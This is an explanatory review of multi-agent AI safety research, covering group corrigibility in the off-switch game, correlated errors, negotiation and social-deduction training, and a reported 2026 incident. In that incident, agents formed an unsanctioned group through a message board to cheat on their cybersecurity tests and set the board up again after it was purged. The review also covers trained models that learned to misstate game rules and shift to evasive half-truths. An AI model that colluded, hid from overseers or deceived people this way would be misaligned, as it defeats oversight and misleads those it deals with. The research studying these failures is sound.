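A corrigible agent lets its principals correct, redirect or shut it down. In theory, an agent can have a reason to allow this if it wants what its principal wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose an action is equally likely to gain the principal 10 points or lose 8. Acting at once is worth 1 point on average. Asking first is worth 5 if the principal approves the action only when it is good. Hadfield-Menell and others formalised this idea in 2017 as the off-switch game. But if the principal decides wrongly in a fraction e of cases, the value of asking falls to 5 − 9e, so the agent does better by acting without asking once e exceeds 4/9.

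*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends the off-switch game to several agents. Each agent can act without permission, wait for the human's decision or switch itself off. An agent is individually corrigible if, when all the other agents are off, waiting is at least as good for it as acting or switching itself off. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium and there is no equilibrium in which some agent would rather act or switch itself off than wait.

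In the simplest example, from an earlier version of the paper, two countries each have an AI system for cyber defence. The systems, A and B, both detect the same threat.

| | B acts | B waits | B is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **A waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **A is off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If B is off, A gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so A is individually corrigible, as is B. But if B acts, A gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting, so both acting is an equilibrium. Both waiting is also an equilibrium, and it gives each agent twice as much. Under the definition, one bad equilibrium is enough to make the group incorrigible, even if the agents would rarely reach it. With these payoffs, A should act only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to act rather than wait.

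Agrawal and colleagues offer this table as an illustration only. Their formal model has one human overseer, and everyone receives the same payoff, so the agents can disagree only about what the payoff will be. An example that fits the model is a firm with two advertising campaigns, each controlled by one agent. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget, and the result is 0.4 times the value of A's campaign plus 0.6 times the value of B's. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. A marketing manager knows the true values but chooses erratically, approving a lone campaign worth 1 point only 73% of the time. The agents then expect these payoffs:

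| | B launches | B waits | B scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **A waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **A scraps its campaign** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

A prefers waiting to launching if B scraps its campaign, by 0.49 to 0.48, but prefers launching if B waits, by 0.41 to 0.39. If A launches, B's best reply is to launch too, for 0.10 instead of 0.03. Both launching is the only equilibrium in which neither agent randomises, and both agents expect less from it than if both had waited. The problem is that an agent that waits gives the manager the option of running only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money, while launching removes that option.

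The failure occurs over a wider range than the example's margin of 0.01 suggests. Agrawal and colleagues proved that an agent alone will wait if its expected gain, positive or negative, is no larger in size than σ²/(2β), where σ is the standard deviation of its belief and β measures how erratic the human is. With both equal to 1, the limit is 0.5. When the other agent is going to launch, the same test applies to what the agent's own campaign would add. For A, that is 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns, which has a mean of 0.384, above the limit of 0.16. If each agent expects to gain m from its own campaign and lose m from the other's, then by the same calculation joint launching is an equilibrium whenever m is above 0.3. When m is between 0.3 and 0.5, both agents would still pass a test of individual corrigibility.

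If the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, B's choice has no effect on A's, so individual corrigibility guarantees group corrigibility for any number of agents. Agrawal and colleagues call this case "knife-edge" because a small departure from it can break the guarantee. For example, if two actions together are worth 0.15 more than that sum, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own action will no longer wait when the other acts, because 0.55 is over the limit. An agent that expects 0.1 will still wait. A small departure therefore endangers only groups with agents that were already close to the limit.

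The theorem proves that individual corrigibility can fail to carry over to a group, but not how often it will. The agents in the model choose simultaneously, cannot communicate and never revise their beliefs, even though each knows that the other disagrees. Each can also override the human's switch, which a well-designed system might prevent. The result also depends on human error. If the manager always chose the best option, waiting could never be worse than acting, because it would only give the manager more options. Uncertainty can also make an agent more likely to defer when it has an opponent. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), a defending agent typically becomes more likely to ask the human as it grows less sure which game it is playing.

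### Errors that copies share

Agents can also fail together without any strategic reason. Suppose 100 agents each make a serious error 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 100 err at once is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. If the agents are identical and always do the same thing, the chance is 1%. The third column below shows a mixture in which one situation in 1,000 makes every agent err, and in the rest each agent errs independently 0.9% of the time.

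| | Independent | Identical | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors among 100 agents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one errs | 63% | 1% | 60% |
| Chance that all 100 err | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that three given agents all err | 0.0001% | 1% | 0.1% |

A test of one agent would give an error rate of about 1% in all three cases. The difference matters most where safety depends on several agents not failing together. For example, if a flaw gets through only when three reviewers all miss it, this is about 1,000 times as likely in the mixture as with independent reviewers. But if a single error is enough to cause a disaster, such as leaking a password, identical agents are safer than independent ones, with a 1% chance of disaster rather than 63%.

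Agents that share weights are not necessarily identical in this sense, because a language model's output is partly random and two copies usually receive different text. A model with a 1% error rate might err in 1% of runs whatever the situation, in which case its copies err independently, or it might err on every run in 1% of situations, in which case all copies that meet one of those situations err together. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to run many copies on the same situation and record how often they fail together.

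The arithmetic is certain, but how strongly deployed agents' errors are correlated is an empirical question. Bisconti and colleagues argue that a supervising model built like the agents it watches may share their biases. This is plausible, but they do not measure it. Anderson describes two ways many agents could become harmful at nearly the same time. A feature of a shared environment, such as a file in a company's codebase, could affect every agent that reads it, or one agent could pass a harmful idea to others. Neither requires an agent with a lasting hidden goal, so evidence that models have no such goals would not rule out these failures. Anderson considers them less dangerous than deliberate plotting by many agents, and he cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and others that found the spread of harmful ideas is currently easy to mitigate.

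Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, identified one internal model as the main participant in the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. They attributed about 5% of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This pattern is consistent with both weaknesses shared among copies of a model and behavior spreading through messages.

### Do unsanctioned groups become more ambitious?

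Anderson also expects groups of agents that form without permission to have more ambitious goals than the agents that formed them, for three reasons he calls formation, drift and selection. He says the core of his argument loosely follows an earlier post by Oak Hu and Alex Mallen on how swarms of agents could indirectly raise the risk of an AI takeover.

An ambitious goal requires more computing power, skill and access, so an agent pursuing one is more likely to get stuck alone and seek allies. For example, if 10% of misbehaving agents had ambitious goals, and half of those tried to recruit others, compared with a tenth of the rest, ambitious agents would make up 36% of the recruiters. Ambitious goals would then be much more common among groups than among single agents, though most groups would still have modest aims.

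This step is plausible, but it assumes that agents get stuck because their goals are ambitious. They can also get stuck on an ordinary task that is too hard for them. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents seem to have sought each other out mainly after getting stuck on their assigned tests. Anderson replies that as agents become more capable, those that still get stuck will increasingly be the ones with ambitious goals. That may not happen if developers keep giving agents harder tasks.

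Drift is a change in agents' goals within a group. If agents occasionally acquire new goals, the ambitious ones give their holders more reason to seek influence, so those goals should spread further. Anderson calls this more speculative. How far a goal spreads depends on how often agents promote it and how often others accept it. If agents promote one goal three times as often as another, but each attempt is only a quarter as likely to succeed, that goal will spread less. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether ambitious goals spread more readily per attempt.

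OpenAI cleared the agents' first message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. Anderson argues that such purges select for the groups that are most persistent and best hidden, and therefore most ambitious. Persistence is reasonable to expect, but the step to ambition is conjecture. An ambitious group needs resources, and using them may expose it, whereas a group that wants little can stay small and quiet. Anderson adds that accounts of these incidents will enter future training data and could teach later models to form groups, though he does not expect a large effect.

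He concedes that the incident gives mixed evidence. The group kept to the unambitious goal of obtaining answers to its cybersecurity tests. MINT's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes agents that accepted near-certain failure at their own task to help the group's projects. Agents can therefore take on a group's aims, but those projects were still about passing the tests. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, warns that the reasoning a model writes out may not reflect how it reached its output. If so, the agents' messages and notes are weak evidence of their aims.

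### How much single-agent alignment would solve

Groups can also be safer than their members. If three independent agents each err 1% of the time and the majority decides, the error rate falls to 0.03%. In the mixture described earlier, where some errors have a shared cause, it falls to 0.12%, so voting still removes most errors. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which agents worked on mathematics problems with a public message board and a shared library of successful submissions. Cheating emerged after one agent found a flaw in the evaluation system, but other agents later challenged the cheating without outside intervention. The agents could also report problems privately, but nobody was actively monitoring those reports.

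Developers can also design for diversity. Anderson recommends that monitors come from a different model family than the agents they watch. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Microphysics* that developers choose who can message whom, what each agent remembers and whether agents decide in turn or all at once. If an arrangement causes harm, changing it may prevent that harm without retraining any model. But diversity can make it harder for agents to coordinate, as the two copies of GPT-3.5 with different driving conventions showed.

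Anderson's own account of the incident provides the strongest support for focusing on individual agents. The agents would probably not have found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so better-aligned agents might never have formed the group.

Better forms of corrigibility might also avoid the failure in the advertising example. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks deference to humans strictly above task reward, so that no amount of reward can outweigh it. It proves that an agent with this ranking is corrigible in an off-switch game, even when the agent observes only part of the situation. The advertising agents stop waiting to gain a few hundredths of a point, so agents with Nayebi's ranking would presumably keep waiting. This is an extrapolation, because the proof concerns one agent and one human. The proof also assumes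 the agent has this ranking, and developers still have to train a language model to have it.

Deference that rests on uncertainty is fragile even in a single agent. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that this deference can disappear if the game repeats, the human is not fully rational or asking carries a penalty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and others in which private information leads even aligned agents to resist shutdown. Some apparent group problems may therefore be weaknesses that each agent already had, and fixing them in the individual agents would help the group as well.

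How much risk would remain if every agent were aligned depends on what "aligned" means. Agents that faithfully serve rival principals can still come into conflict, and agents with the same goal can still fail to coordinate. Even an agent with good values may have no reason to refuse a harmless-looking part of a cyberattack, because it cannot see the rest.

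## Experiments that train agents against one another

Language models start out more cooperative than the untrained networks used in most opponent-shaping research, and several research groups have tested whether this cooperation persists when the models are trained by playing games. In a typical experiment, a small open model plays a game thousands of times, the game's rules determine the reward, and reinforcement learning updates the model's weights after each batch of games.

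### Self-play in zero-sum games

Self-play trains a model against current or earlier copies of itself. It has worked well for board games because the opponent gets stronger along with the learner. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language models with tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a simple negotiation game. All three are zero-sum, meaning one side's gain equals the other's loss. The same model played both sides, with a prompt that stated its role. The winner received a reward of 1 and the loser −1, and both received 0 for a draw.

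Some roles are easier to win than others, which distorts the advantage. Suppose the player who moves first in tic-tac-toe averages +0.4 and the second player −0.4. The average over both is zero, so measuring against it would give every win the same advantage of +1, even though winning as the second player takes better play. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a separate running average, b, for each role in each game. After each result R, they compute

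b ← αb + (1 − α)R and advantage = R − b,

where α sets how slowly the average changes. In the example, a win then has an advantage of about 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. A draw counts against the first player and in favour of the second.

Without this correction, the reasoning the model wrote before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none within 100 to 200 updates, until some responses contained only the move. Average scores on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%, whereas with the correction they rose from 40% to 47%. Liu and colleagues call this failure "thinking collapse". It would also hinder anyone who monitors agents by reading their reasoning.

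With the correction, self-play improved the models at tasks unrelated to the games. Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters and no instruction training, rose from 34.0% to 44.5% on average across eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter version rose from 39.5% to 49.6%. Models with more prior training gained less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points, and a Qwen model that had already trained on reasoning tasks gained 1.4. Training the 4-billion-parameter model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised its average to 39.7%, about half the gain from self-play.

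Across the three training games and three new ones, the self-trained model won 59.5% of its matches against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, up from 18.7% before training. An ordinary instruction-tuned model with no game training won nearly as often, at 57.6%, and did better at the negotiation game, winning 46.2% of matches to the self-trained model's 33.2%. Standard training therefore seems to teach much of what self-play taught this raw model.

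Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) object in *STRATAGEM* that rewarding only wins and losses can teach tricks that work in just one game. A poker model earns the same reward whether it wins by knowing that a king beats a queen, which is useless elsewhere, or by listing the possible cases and calculating the expected value of each, which also helps in mathematics. SPIRAL's data suggest that the more general habits do transfer, but unevenly. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions, while expected-value calculation appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions.

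Feng and colleagues have GPT-4 grade the reasoning in a sample of games. One grade, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the reasoning is. The other, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens as the game goes on. They multiply the original advantage by φ and add 0.2ψ. A win with an advantage of 0.6 rises to 0.8 if its reasoning gets the top grade on both measures. If the reasoning is entirely game-specific and gets worse from turn to turn, the same win drops to −0.2, so training discourages it.

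On AMC, a school mathematics competition, this method scored 60%. The untrained model scored 50%, and SPIRAL scored 45% when Feng and colleagues retrained it from its published code. However, Liu and colleagues had reported 61.6% for SPIRAL with the same base model on the same test. The gap between the two SPIRAL scores is as large as this method's lead over the lower one, so the comparison does not settle whether grading the reasoning helps. The objection is still reasonable, and it applies to any training that rewards only the final result.

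### Greedy play in mixed-motive games

Zero-sum games cannot show whether training makes a model less cooperative, because players have nothing to gain by cooperating. Piche and colleagues therefore used three social dilemmas. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, using naive multi-agent learning.

The first game was the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs. The researchers disguised it by calling the actions A and B and leaving out the game's name. In the second game, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both can see all the values. The players' combined score is highest when each item goes to whoever values it more, but each can gain by claiming everything.

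The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds secrets and conversation. One round works as follows:

1. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values each at 1.
2. Each player sends the other one message, which may be true or false.
3. Both players state at the same time how many coins they want. If the claims add up to ten or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims.
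4. Both players see the hands and the claims before the next round, so any lie about a hand comes to light.

Suppose a cooperative player tells the truth, claims all ten coins when it has the winning hand and claims none when it has the losing hand. A greedy player always claims ten. If each player has the winning hand half of the time, their average payoffs per round are:

| | B cooperates | B is greedy |
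|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 50, 50 | 25, 52.5 |
| **A is greedy** | 52.5, 25 | 27.5, 27.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with a weak temptation. Whatever the other player does, a greedy player gains only 2.5 points and the other loses 25. If the players meet repeatedly and greed brings permanent retaliation, cooperation is rational whenever the discount factor is at least 0.1, compared with ½ in the standard game.

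Even so, every model family ended up playing greedily in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models began with payoffs above the greedy level and drifted down to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly rose above that level before falling back, while the Llama and Gemma models started low and went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins. The trained pairs earned 27.5 each, exactly the figure in the table.

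The head start was therefore real in the simplest game, but training on selfish rewards removed it. The players were copies of one model, so a cooperative model would always have met a cooperative partner. The training update did not take this into account, because it credited each player's moves only with that player's own result. Piche and colleagues found no difference when they varied the number of rounds at random instead of fixing it at ten, although a known last round can undermine cooperation.

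Rewarding both players with the sum of their payoffs produced the opposite behaviour. These agents earned 49.9 points each in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum. Against greedy agents, they earned only 17.5, while the greedy agents earned 50.6. The simple cooperative rule would earn 25, so the trained cooperators were even easier to exploit than the table suggests.

### Learning to mislead

The greedy agents gained nothing by lying to copies of themselves, since a copy would claim every coin whatever it heard. The outcome was different when Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI. The Qwen model did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to win more than its opponent, and the gap kept growing.

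One of the trained agent's tactics was to misstate the rules. For example, if GPT-OSS-120B held rock and the agent held scissors, the agent would say that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that GPT-OSS-120B should claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In its written reasoning, it calculated the split but did not consider that the other player might be deceiving it.

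A similar run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, produced the same kind of exploitation after about 150 steps. It took around 56 hours on one graphics processor and $300 in fees, so almost any business could afford it. But this was a single run, and the researchers set both opponents to a low level of reasoning effort. A model that reasoned for longer might have noticed that rock beats scissors, and today's leading models are much stronger than either opponent. The same training method produced honest messages against one partner and false ones against another, so a developer who tested only by watching copies of the agent play each other would have seen no lying.

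Bargaining experiments link profit and dishonesty more directly. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had a buyer and a seller exchange messages while bargaining over goods such as a bag of rice. The buyer had a private maximum price and the seller had a private minimum. The maximum was always above the minimum, so a deal could always benefit both. In each round, both sides named a price, and they traded at the midpoint if the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's.

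Another model, GPT-5.2, saw both limits and rated honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (complete openness). Commercial models with no special training scored only about 1, the rating for misleading but technically true statements, when they knew more than the other side. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its own profit, it got better deals and became less honest. When they trained buyer and seller together, the two bargained aggressively, with results that favoured the seller and produced less total benefit than untrained agents did. The price only divides the benefit in this game, so a lower total means that more negotiations failed.

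Larger models can also gain an advantage from such training. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model learned to bargain from economic rewards. It went from naive offers to elaborate persuasion, and in new negotiations it captured more than twice as much of the available surplus as GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. It also kept its advantage against stronger counterparties it had not faced in training. A company could therefore have a commercial reason to train its own negotiator this way instead of using a general-purpose model that someone else has trained to be helpful.

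### Training agents to reciprocate

The main remedy Piche and colleagues tested was Advantage Alignment, which trains agents to reciprocate. They made two practical additions to the method. They estimated the expected result by comparing scores from several complete games with the same random events, such as the same sequence of hands. They also used an earlier version of the agent as the opponent in about half of the games, so that the agent could not adapt only to its latest version.

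They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct in this way eight times, from different random starting points. In Trust-and-Split, the average payoffs per round were:

| Agent | Partner | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
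| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The agents gained most of the benefit of cooperation with each other and lost little to greedy players. They also took advantage of partners that always cooperated, since a partner that never retaliates gives them no incentive to hold back. This was clearer in Split No-Comm, where the agents earned 134.0 and an unconditional cooperator earned 102.7.

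As a harder test, Piche and colleagues froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new agents against them with ordinary selfish rewards, to see whether the new agents could find a weakness. The frozen agents retaliated, so the new agents learned to cooperate because that earned them the most reward. Selfish training against GPT-OSS-120B had instead produced an agent that lied. The new agents were again small models, so the result doesn't rule out a cleverer attack.

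Prompting takes less compute than training. A model instructed to play tit for tat did so in the prisoner's dilemma without further training. Instructions did not produce robust cooperation in the two splitting games, where the model had to work out what counted as cooperation from the values of the items.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and measured what the agents earned with copies of themselves:

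| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No earlier opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison of matched games | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

In all three games, every run became greedy without the Advantage Alignment term, even though the agents still practised against earlier versions of themselves. In Split No-Comm, the agents cooperated only when they had this practice, but in Trust-and-Split they didn't need it. Comparing matched games mattered most in Trust-and-Split, where results vary widely with the hands dealt and the wording of the messages. In the prisoner's dilemma, only the players' moves are random, so all games already match.

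Two of the eight runs became greedy despite the full method. If those two earned the greedy payoff of 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, the other six must have averaged about 46, so the overall average of 41.6 describes neither group well. The failures seem to have had a technical cause. The software that generated the agents' text and the software that updated the weights began to assign different probabilities to the same text, which led to bad updates and then to responses that broke the required format.

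The method also failed on a model from another family. When the researchers trained Olmo 3, an open model of similar size, on Trust-and-Split with the settings they had used for Qwen, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. They had not tuned the settings for Olmo 3, so better ones may exist. But the method is sensitive to its settings even with Qwen. If β, the weight on the extra term, is too small, the agents become greedy, and if it is too large, they can increase the term by doing badly themselves, because the term is also positive when both players' advantages are negative. A laboratory could check for such failures before releasing a model, but could not assume that the method had worked.

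### Shaping a partner across its updates

ShapeLLM, the trial-and-error method of Garcia Segura and colleagues, does not assume that the partner learns in a particular way. In their experiments, each trial had five 20-round episodes of a simple game. The partner was a naive learner that updated its weights after every episode, while the shaper updated only after the whole trial, using its total reward over all 100 rounds.

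The shaper's prompt gives the latest pair of moves and a running count of how often each combination has occurred, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3" in the prisoner's dilemma. The count carries over from one episode to the next, so the shaper can detect changes in its partner's behaviour without access to the partner's weights. The partner's prompt gives only the latest moves.

Both agents were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. After training, each pair played 100 games, with these average payoffs per round:

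| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator earns 4, so a score of 3.96 means that the shaper defected almost every time while its partner kept cooperating. The shaper first reduced its cooperation sharply, then held it steady long enough to keep the partner cooperating, and finally cut most of what remained.

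The extortion strategies of Press and Dyson could never extract this much from a partner that responds well, because such a partner can always secure 1 point by defecting. The victim here ended with 0.10, so it had not learned this most basic defence. A more capable learner, or one that took larger steps, would probably have escaped. The result shows that a small model can exploit a poor learner without access to its weights, but not that it could keep a competent learner's score this low.

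In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face, but both do very badly if neither swerves. The shaper committed early on to driving straight, and its partner learned to swerve. In stag hunt, a game of trust, two hunters earn 4 points each if both hunt a stag, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Nine out of ten naive pairs settled for hares, which earned each hunter 1 point. With a shaper present, every pair hunted the stag, and neither player was worse off.

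The last row of the table needs more cautious interpretation because the researchers raised the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, which made mutual cooperation its highest-reward outcome. The shaper then led its partner to cooperate as well. This shows that a shaper can guide a selfish learner towards a good result if someone first sets the shaper's rewards to favour that result.

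Garcia Segura and colleagues also tested whether the extra information alone explained the shaper's success. They gave one naive learner a similar count of past moves, but restarted the count at each episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players still ended at 1.00. In chicken, the better-informed player seemed to gain, with 2.60 against 1.38. But when the researchers changed the letters that stood for its opponent's actions, the result reversed to 1.00 against 3.00. The new letters had changed how often the opponent swerved at the start of training, and that determined which player scored higher, so the effect of a small change in wording can be mistaken for strategic skill.

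Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained larger models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They added a simplified form of LOLA's extra term to ordinary training, leaving out the calculations that make LOLA impractical at this size. Their cooperative game rewards a speaker and a listener equally when the listener identifies an object from few clues. In their competitive game, an attacker tries to make a defender say a secret word. They report better results than with standard training, including on other multi-agent tasks. However, neither training game is a social dilemma, because the players' interests coincide completely in the first and conflict completely in the second.

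### Larger models and more than two players

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reported training models with games for four to six players. In one of them, Werewolves, two players secretly belong to the werewolf team, and the villagers have to identify them through discussion and vote them out. The models first learned to imitate winning turns by stronger models. In the second stage, which used reinforcement learning, the learner played one seat, fixed copies of the model from the first stage played its teammates, and Google's Gemma-3-27B played the opposing team.

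The researchers trained on three games and tested on those and three others. The figures are win rates against Gemma-3-27B:

| Model | Games | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Trained | 29.2% | 48.9% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | New | 19.7% | 32.5% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Trained | 33.3% | 56.7% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | New | 38.6% | 39.7% | 54.4% |
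| Qwen3-32B | Trained | 42.2% | 61.4% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | New | 45.8% | 48.3% | 55.6% |

Training nearly erased the effect of size on the familiar games, but the gains on new games were smaller and less reliable. The 54.4% for the 4-billion-parameter model comes from step 180, the best point in its training. By step 240 it had fallen to 44.7%, while the win rate on familiar games was still rising. Ten shorter runs, for which the researchers did not pick the best point, averaged 45.8%. Feng and colleagues described this problem, in which a model keeps getting better at the games it trains on by learning things that do not help elsewhere.

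Training also changed how the models deceived. Players on the hidden side knowingly made false statements in 13% of speeches after imitation and 8% after 180 steps of reinforcement learning. Over the same period, their accusations against players they knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 34%. An accusation is safer than a false factual claim because the record of the game cannot disprove it.

The change carried over to a separate test in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news from a user. After 240 steps, outright false answers had fallen from 47% to 31%, but partial lies, such as evasion and concealment, had risen from 27% to 45%. A test that counted only false statements would have recorded an improvement, even though the share of truthful answers had not changed significantly.

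The models' gains in deception depended on the opponent. The 4-billion-parameter model's win rate on the hidden side rose from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma-3-27B but stayed at 37.5% against a Qwen opponent it had not played before. The skills of the majority side, such as sharing information and coordinating votes, improved results against both opponents. He and colleagues suggest that training against more varied opponents might produce deception that transfers better. If so, the variety that makes an agent more robust in mixed-motive games could also help it deceive a wider range of opponents.

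In October, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, had reported less success when they rewarded models only for winning. In their version of Werewolf, the win rate of the learner's side reached 88% during training but ended near 38%. Their models did not begin by imitating stronger players, which may partly explain the difference. More specific rewards worked better. When they rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for identifying each player's team, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%. Rewards for steering other players' votes also worked, though less reliably. These rewards train models to persuade, whether or not they do so honestly.

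These games have more than two players, but in most of the experiments only one player was learning. He and colleagues also tried self-play, with one model in every seat on both teams. The model's win rates rose at first, but near step 90 it began to produce text that ran to the length limit, and restarting did not help. None of the 12 runs with a single learner collapsed. The hardest case in the theory, in which many separate agents learn at once, therefore remains almost untested in language models.

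### From pairs to populations

The Trust-and-Split results allow a rough estimate of how greedy agents would fare in a larger population. Suppose agents from a large population are paired for a full ten-round game. If every partner always cooperates, a greedy agent earns 50.6 per round and an Advantage Alignment agent 44.9. If every partner uses Advantage Alignment, the greedy agent earns 30.0 and the Advantage Alignment agent 41.6. In a mixture of these two kinds of partner, the greedy agent earns more unless at least about a third of the population uses Advantage Alignment.

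If the rest of the population is greedy, an Advantage Alignment agent needs far fewer reciprocating partners like itself, about one in ten, to earn more than a greedy agent. Greed is therefore most profitable among agents that are helpful and never retaliate. Developers may produce such agents by training each model only to assist people. A company that chose its training method by profit alone would have good reason to train agents that exploit them.

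This calculation assumes that partners stay together long enough to respond to each other. In a large market, an agent may cheat once and move on, or return under another name, so the pair experiments may understate the danger where agents are anonymous. Agents in these games also cannot warn others about a partner, refuse to play or ask a person to intervene. These options could support cooperation without retaliation between the two players, so the experiments may overstate the danger in well-run markets. They also leave out third parties, who may suffer when players retaliate over a shared resource or when sellers cooperate to keep prices high.

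Piche and colleagues also trained each agent on a single game with no other tasks, which is much narrower than a commercial laboratory's training. A laboratory would mix competitive play with training for honesty and helpfulness, which might limit the drift toward greed or might only confine it to situations that resemble the games. To find out, researchers would have to train a model on such a mixture and then test it both in unfamiliar negotiations and in ordinary work for a user.

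## Experiments in which agents adapt without retraining

Most companies that deploy agents never train a model. They write instructions for an existing model and connect it to their tools, so its weights don't change as it interacts with other agents. Its behavior in those interactions depends on the dispositions it starts with and how it responds to what it reads along the way. Researchers can study both by prompting the model, which costs far less than training, so many of these experiments cover larger and newer models than the training experiments do.

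### What models choose before anything has happened

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of dispositions in dangerous situations. Its scenarios are based on the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of about 1,600 risks. GPT-5.1 picked out the risks that involve several actors, matched each to one or more of six simple two-player games, and wrote scenarios with payoffs to match. Filtering left 1,535 scenarios. In one, a prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must either accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state makes the same choice. Other scenarios are games of chicken, stag hunts, or games in which the players mainly need to match each other's choice.

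Fifteen models each answered both sides of every scenario, once, with no communication between the sides. The researchers counted how often the two answers together produced the highest total payoff. The models managed this in 61% of cases overall and in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas. An earlier version with 2,009 scenarios, which EuroSafeAI's *Multi-Agent AI Safety* summarises, gave similar figures of 62% and 44%. The averages conceal very large differences between models:

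| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 92% | 70% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 87% | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% | 35% |

General capability does not explain the ranking, since Llama 3.3 70B is a much weaker model than GPT-5.2. A single "cooperativeness" score also doesn't describe a model well. Gemini 3 Flash rarely reached the best outcome in prisoner's dilemmas but shared the top score in stag hunts, where cooperating is also in a player's own interest if the partner cooperates.

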